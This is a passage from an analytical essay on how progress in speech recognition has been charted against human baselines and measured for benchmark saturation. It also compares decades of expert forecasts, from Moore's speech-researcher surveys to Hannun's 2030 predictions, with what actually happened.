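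Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, an update by Kiela and others in 2023, gives the formula. Each score X becomes

$$\frac{X - H}{|S - H|}$$

where H is the human score and S the best baseline in the paper that introduced the test. Every line starts at −1 and crosses zero at human level.

Both S and H are hard to choose for Switchboard. With Microsoft's 5.9% as the human score, IBM's 8.0% from 2015 appears at −0.16 if the line starts with Cambridge's 19.3% in 2000. If the line starts with the 43% of 1995, which was measured on different recordings, IBM's result appears at −0.06 and seems close to human level. The choice of human score also changes when the line reaches zero. It crosses zero in 2016 with a human score of 5.9%, touches zero in 2017 with IBM's 5.1%, and never reaches zero with the 4% that researchers quoted before then.

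LibriSpeech isn't in these charts, and it wouldn't fit their pattern. The best baseline in the paper that introduced the corpus had an error rate of 5.51% on test-clean, and the only human baseline is 5.83%, so the line would start above human level. On test-other, the machine baseline of 13.97% was slightly worse than the human 12.69%, and a machine probably closed the gap within the same year. By this measure, machines reached human level faster on a speech test from 2015 than on any of the language tests that are supposed to show the acceleration. This is because the test's designers started with a good recogniser and its human baseline came from hurried crowd workers. The time to human level depends on the size of the initial gap as well as the speed of progress, and dividing by the gap hides its size.

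Stanford's AI Index uses a different scale, on which human performance is 100%. MUFG's *Select AI index technical performance benchmarks vs. human performance* (2025), a bank's reproduction of the chart, shows competition mathematics starting at 8% and a reading test at 82%. On that scale Switchboard would have started at 86% in 2000, because a recogniser with a WER of 19.3% scores 80.7, compared with 94.1 for a person. The same system is at −1 on Kiela's chart. Both scales are valid, but progress over the next 16 years looks much larger on Kiela's.

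Comparing only the tests that have reached human level makes newer tests look faster, even if the typical time hasn't changed. In a chart from 2021, for example, a test published in 2018 would be counted only if it reached human level within three years. Charts that also include tests still below human level partly avoid this problem. Contextual AI's update shows BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, still well short of the human score in 2023.

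Editors also choose which results to report. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, the AI Index team explains that it analysed some 50 tests but published just over 20, dropping some because there had been so little progress. On ImageNet, the best accuracy had risen by only 0.1 percentage points in a year. Leaving out such results is reasonable in a survey of news, but it will make progress across the field look faster than it is.

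Test conditions have also changed. Switchboard came with training calls of the same kind, many of them by the test speakers, while newer tests often give a language model only a handful of examples or none. Contextual AI thinks this made the curves slightly less steep. That would make recent progress look slower, so the speed-up on recent tests is probably real. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) records a one-year gain of 48.9 percentage points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the 2026 edition, records one of 30 points on Humanity's Last Exam. These gains are enough to show the speed-up without the Switchboard curve, which adds little evidence.

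### Measuring saturation without a human score

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation without reference to human performance. A test is saturated when its leading systems are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation, which a new method may end. By these definitions, Switchboard stagnated in the 2000s but was not yet saturated when systems reached human parity in 2016, since it still distinguished better systems from worse ones for several more years.

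Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, s₁ and s₅, with the expected noise:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{0.5}}}}, \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}$$

Here n is the number of test items. An ordinary standard error would divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues use its square root so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. An index near 1 means that the differences among the top five are within the noise.

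Of 60 text-based tests for language models, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. The share rose only from 43% among tests less than two years old to 55% among those older than five, and the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. When many properties were analyzed together, age and a small number of items were the most consistent predictors. Keeping the test data private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 tests were private. The sample has a selection effect, because most of the tests had to appear in at least five developers' reports, and developers may drop a test once it no longer makes their models look good.

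The index can be applied to test-clean by treating each word as an item. Excluding FireRedAudio as an outlier, the five lowest scores mentioned so far range from 1.11% to 1.25%, a gap of 0.14 points. With about 50,000 words, the noise is 1.0 point and the index is 0.98, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as very high saturation. If the calculation uses the number of words instead of its square root, the noise falls to 0.07 points and the index to 0.015, which they would class as low. Their own tests were almost as sensitive to this change. Only 18% stayed in the same class, although their order hardly changed.

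For speech, the right count of independent words lies somewhere between 50,000 and its square root, 224. Using 50,000 ignores the clustering of errors by speaker, while using 224 ignores that all the systems transcribe the same recordings. A paired test would show which of the five systems is best, but it requires each system's full output, and leaderboards usually list only the scores.

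## What researchers predicted, and what happened

People have also forecast progress in speech recognition by judgement, without fitting a curve, and many of these forecasts are now old enough to check. Speech researchers have answered the same questions every six years since 1997. Three large surveys asked AI researchers when machines would transcribe accented speech in noise. A few individuals and companies published a date or a supposed limit.

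### Speech researchers, 1997 to 2021

In 1997, the speech researcher Roger Moore asked people attending ASRU, a regular workshop on speech recognition, to write down the year in which each of twelve statements would become true, or an X for "never". The twelfth was that recognition accuracy "equals that of the average (individual) human transcriber". Of 180 attendees, 81 replied. Their answers were so gloomy that the meeting agreed not to publish them, for fear of the effect on funding agencies. The answers appeared only in Moore (2005), *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, with those of a second survey.

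Three more surveys followed. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, give the medians for all five.

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy equals the average human transcriber's | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Courts, parliaments and inquiries are transcribed automatically | 2020 | 2020 | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
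| TV captioning is automatic and pervasive | 2010 | 2012 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Voice recognition is commonly available at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| People normally book flights by talking to a machine | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| All twelve statements | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |

(Median predicted year, by year of survey.)

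Between 1997 and 2009, the overall median prediction moved 18 years later, so the expected dates receded faster than time passed. Over the next 12 years, it moved only two years later. The predicted date for human-level accuracy moved 15 years later by 2009, then five years earlier in 2015, and did not change after that. The share of people who thought it would never happen rose from 9% to 19%, then fell to 4% and finally to zero. However, only 21 people took part in 2021, compared with 127 in 2009.

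Moore concluded that people tend to put hard problems "a fixed distance into the future". In each of the first two surveys, the most common answers were about ten years ahead. One respondent in 1997 wrote "in 10 years" against every statement, adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25. Respondents also liked round numbers. In a 2016 paper with the same title as the later one, Moore and Marxer show a peak at 2050 in each of the first four surveys.

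The oldest forecast of human-level accuracy, the 1997 median of 2020, was the best, at least for telephone calls. The three checked transcripts that IBM commissioned in 2017 have an average word error rate of 5.3% on the Switchboard part of Hub5'00 and 7.4% on the CallHome part. Microsoft's recogniser got below 5.3% on Switchboard in 2017. IBM's scored 7.8% on CallHome in 2020 and 6.8% in 2021, so it fell below 7.4% in between. The 1997 forecast was therefore right to within about three years, and it was made 23 years ahead. Some of this accuracy must be luck, since the individual answers ranged from 1997 to 3001. The respondents of 2003 and 2009 made less accurate forecasts, even though they knew more.

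In 2021, IBM's system matched its best human transcriber on both parts of the test, but the median respondent that year still expected human-level accuracy to take another nine years. Respondents presumably weren't thinking of Hub5'00. The statement doesn't specify a kind of speech, and someone who pictures a noisy meeting will give a later date than someone who pictures a phone call. In the 2015 survey, answers ranged from 2013 to 2136.

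### Accents in a noisy environment

The surveys of AI researchers used a more specific target. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked when machines would match a typical person at transcribing speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment". The question didn't specify a test set or an error rate, and a typical person is a lower standard than a professional transcriber. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, even if nobody built a product.

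Grace and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 2016. They invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people responded. Each person saw some of the 32 tasks, and 33 people answered the one on speech. Half of the sample gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and the others gave the chance of success by certain years. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% after 7.8 years, in spring 2024.

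The median answer in the same survey gives a different date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) lists the answers of the 17 people who were asked to name a year for the speech item. Their median for a 50% chance was 10 years, or 2026, and their answers ranged from three to 20 years.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the questions between June and August, with 738 responses. According to Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the median date for the speech item was 2027, compared with 2026 in the survey six years earlier. The third survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and collected about 250 estimates for each task. The expected dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier on average. Respondents placed a handful of tasks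 more than ten years away, and speech was not among them.

People who tried to score the 2016 survey disagreed about whether machines had met its condition for speech transcription. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, marked the speech item as achieved by February 2023. Alexander dates it to 2022 in his first table but lists it as not yet achieved in two later ones. An article in Interactive AI Magazine expresses hope that true parity in commercial applications is "on the near horizon", which is a harder standard than matching a typical person.

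In the 2024 listening tests, which come closest to the survey's wording, OpenAI's Whisper did at least as well as people in noise, including on second-language speakers. Whisper large-v3, the version that matched listeners in pub noise, came out in November 2023. On this evidence, machines have probably met the survey's condition, and because the survey only required a laboratory to be within a year of success, the task became feasible around the end of 2022. Some doubt remains because people were still ahead on sentences with no helpful context, and nobody seems to have tested current machines and typical listeners on many native accents and noise together.

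If that reading is right, the averaged forecast from 2016 was very good, only about a year and a half too late. The forecast from summer 2022 was much worse, because the median respondent expected to wait five years for something that was a few months away. Alexander found the same pattern across the 2022 survey, with respondents giving dates several years ahead even for tasks that machines had already done, such as playing poker at championship level. He thinks people choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem of medium difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. Over all 32 tasks, the median predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys.

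The verdict on a single ambiguous item can noticeably change the grade of a whole survey. Levermore used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. Levermore scored the forecasts 5.5 years after the survey, rounding each one down to the last probability reached. The median respondent had given the speech item a 10% chance after five years and 50% after ten, so Levermore used 10%. The item was counted as achieved, so its score is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. If it were counted as not achieved, its score would be 0.01. Averaged over 32 items, the difference is 0.025, which would improve the experts' overall score from 0.21 to about 0.185. For comparison, moving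 all of their dates earlier by a factor of 1.2 changed the score by only 0.03.

Speech researchers were more pessimistic than AI researchers in general. In 2015 they predicted that machines would reach human-level transcription in 2030, while AI researchers asked in 2016 predicted 2024–26. The speech researchers' target was harder in one respect, because it was the accuracy of a transcriber rather than a typical person, but the AI researchers' target included accents and noise.

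### Dates and limits that individuals put in print

*Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition* (Schreiber, 2006) quotes Gates saying in October 1997 that within ten years "we will have perfected speech recognition" well enough for it to become a standard part of the computer interface. This prediction clearly failed. Ten years later, the best published error rate on the Switchboard part was still around 16%, and few people used speech recognition regularly before 2010. The predictions researchers gave in Moore's first survey, also in 1997, were much closer.

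The inventor Ray Kurzweil published several predictions with dates in 1990 and 1999, and Moore added some of them to the survey in 2003. Kurzweil expected people to create most text by dictation by 2009, but that year 56% of the speech researchers said this would never happen. He expected telephones that translate between two languages to arrive in the 2000s, but the median answer in 2009 was 2040. He also expected people to interact with computers mostly through gestures and spoken conversation by 2019. In 2021, the median answer for this was 2050.

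At the start of 2017, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gave a 60% chance that machines would beat people on most recognised speech benchmarks by the end of the year. He suggested that "most" could mean 7 out of 10 tests named by experts, and that beating people meant doing better than the average person and competitively with a team. By December, Microsoft had matched IBM's best transcriber on the Switchboard part, and machines had beaten Baidu's crowd workers on test-clean. But people were 3.5 points ahead on the CallHome part, and in Baidu's 2015 tests they had been far ahead in real noise and on most accents. The forecast probably failed, although it could have come true if the experts had chosen mostly tests of read speech.

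Two predictions underestimated later progress. In 2015, Amodei and colleagues suspected that a general-purpose recogniser could improve little further on clean read speech without being adapted to the material. Their Deep Speech 2 had a word error rate of 5.33% on LibriSpeech's test-clean set. In 2022, the original Whisper scored 2.7%, about half that rate, without such adaptation or any training on LibriSpeech's recordings. By 2026, Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus had reached 1.11%, though it may have been trained on LibriSpeech's training set.

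The other came from IBM. In 2017, Saon and colleagues called parity on the CallHome part "a distant dream", with their recogniser at 10.3% and their best transcriber at 6.8%. The system that Tüske and colleagues described four years later scored 6.8%. They had tuned its settings on those very calls, but the gap had been 3.5 points, and few people would call four years distant. At the pace of 2015 to 2017, when the CallHome error rate was halving every 4.9 years, the fall from 10.3% to 6.8% would have taken

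$$4.9 \times \log_2 \frac{10.3}{6.8} \approx 2.9$$

years. A simple extrapolation would therefore have been about a year too early, and more useful than the phrase.

### Hannun's predictions for 2030

*The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, August 2021) made nine predictions and warned that many would prove wrong. Five of the nine can already be checked against what has happened.

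| Prediction for 2030 | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pre-training without transcripts is here to stay | True so far |
| Researchers stop publishing papers about a lower WER on a common benchmark | Largely true of Switchboard, only partly of LibriSpeech |
| Recognisers pass on something richer than a transcript | Happening, but in another form |
| Machines do 99% of commercial transcription | Open |
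| Voice assistants improve, but only incrementally | Too cautious |

The other four predictions are that most recognition will run on the user's device, that devices will commonly train their own models, that networks with most connections removed will be a main line of research, and that recognisers will adapt closely to each user. Error rates on public tests don't measure any of these. There is good reason to want recognisers to adapt to each user. Hannun cites an experiment in which giving a recogniser the user's contact list raised the share of names it recognised from 2.4% to 73.5%.

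Pre-training is still in use. The encoder of Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR, for example, first learned to predict codes for hidden segments of audio. Benchmark papers have not quite disappeared either. Nobody seems to compete for the Switchboard record any more, but companies still publish their LibriSpeech scores, and the Open ASR Leaderboard still ranks systems by WER.

Hannun imagined the richer output as a graph of weighted alternative wordings, which a voice assistant could use to compare what the speaker might have said. Speech language models achieve much the same result by passing the encoder's vectors straight to the language model, without a transcript.

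The 99% figure is hard to check without knowing how much transcription people buy. Microsoft's commercial service in 2022 cost less than a thirtieth of what human services charged for similar accuracy on the Switchboard part, which supports the figure, but some customers evidently still paid for human transcription.

Hannun expected voice assistants to improve slowly because speech recognition was no longer what held them back. They still had to learn to hold a conversation and answer questions on any subject, and Hannun did not expect anyone to solve these language problems by 2030. The diagnosis was good, but progress was faster than Hannun expected. According to Alexander, AI became better at answering open-ended factual questions than an expert with internet access in 2022, little more than a year after Hannun wrote.

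Hannun also thought that recognisers had reached, or would soon reach, the lowest error rate possible on short utterances taken out of context. This was nearly right for clean audiobooks but premature for short clips of other speech, on which error rates have kept falling.

### Where the errors came from

The dates predicted in the surveys moved back fastest while error rates were barely falling. The best score on the Switchboard part hardly improved between 2002 and 2011, and the second and third surveys, in 2003 and 2009, fell within that period. Respondents to both seem to have assumed that progress would stay slow. Their answers about methods suggest why, since people who expected to keep the same tools had good reason to expect the same trend. In 2003, 41% thought that most recognisers would never completely abandon the hidden Markov model, the chain of states on which nearly every system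 then relied, and 47% thought the same of n-gram language models. IBM's record systems of 2020 and 2021 used neither.

By the 2015 survey, deep networks were in use. The median predicted date for the end of the hidden Markov model moved from 2033 to 2025, and the predicted date for human-level accuracy also moved earlier. Respondents changed their predictions only after error rates had fallen.

Vague targets caused a different kind of error, which more knowledge of the technology could not have prevented. Whether 2020 was a good forecast for human-level transcription depends on which human transcribers are used for comparison and what they are transcribing. Brundage's forecast didn't list the tests to be used, and the AI researchers' speech item didn't specify how much noise or which accents. A forecaster could have settled most of this in advance by naming a test set, a human baseline and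 the scoring rules.

Forecasts about how people would use speech recognition went wrong for reasons that error rates don't measure. In 1997, the median speech researcher expected people to book flights by talking to a machine by 2007. By 2015, 41% thought this would never become normal, and several pointed out that booking on a website is easier. Dictation was the prediction researchers were most confident about in the first survey. Nobody answered "never", and the median respondent expected it on most new PCs within three years, but in 2021 the median respondent said this had happened in 2020. Many people at the 1997 meeting had been sure that computers would come with dictation, but much less sure that anyone would use it.

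People can also start using voice recognition before it is as accurate as a human transcriber. Moore and Marxer report that respondents in 2021 agreed voice recognition was commonly available at home, but thought it was still nine years from matching the accuracy of an average human transcriber.
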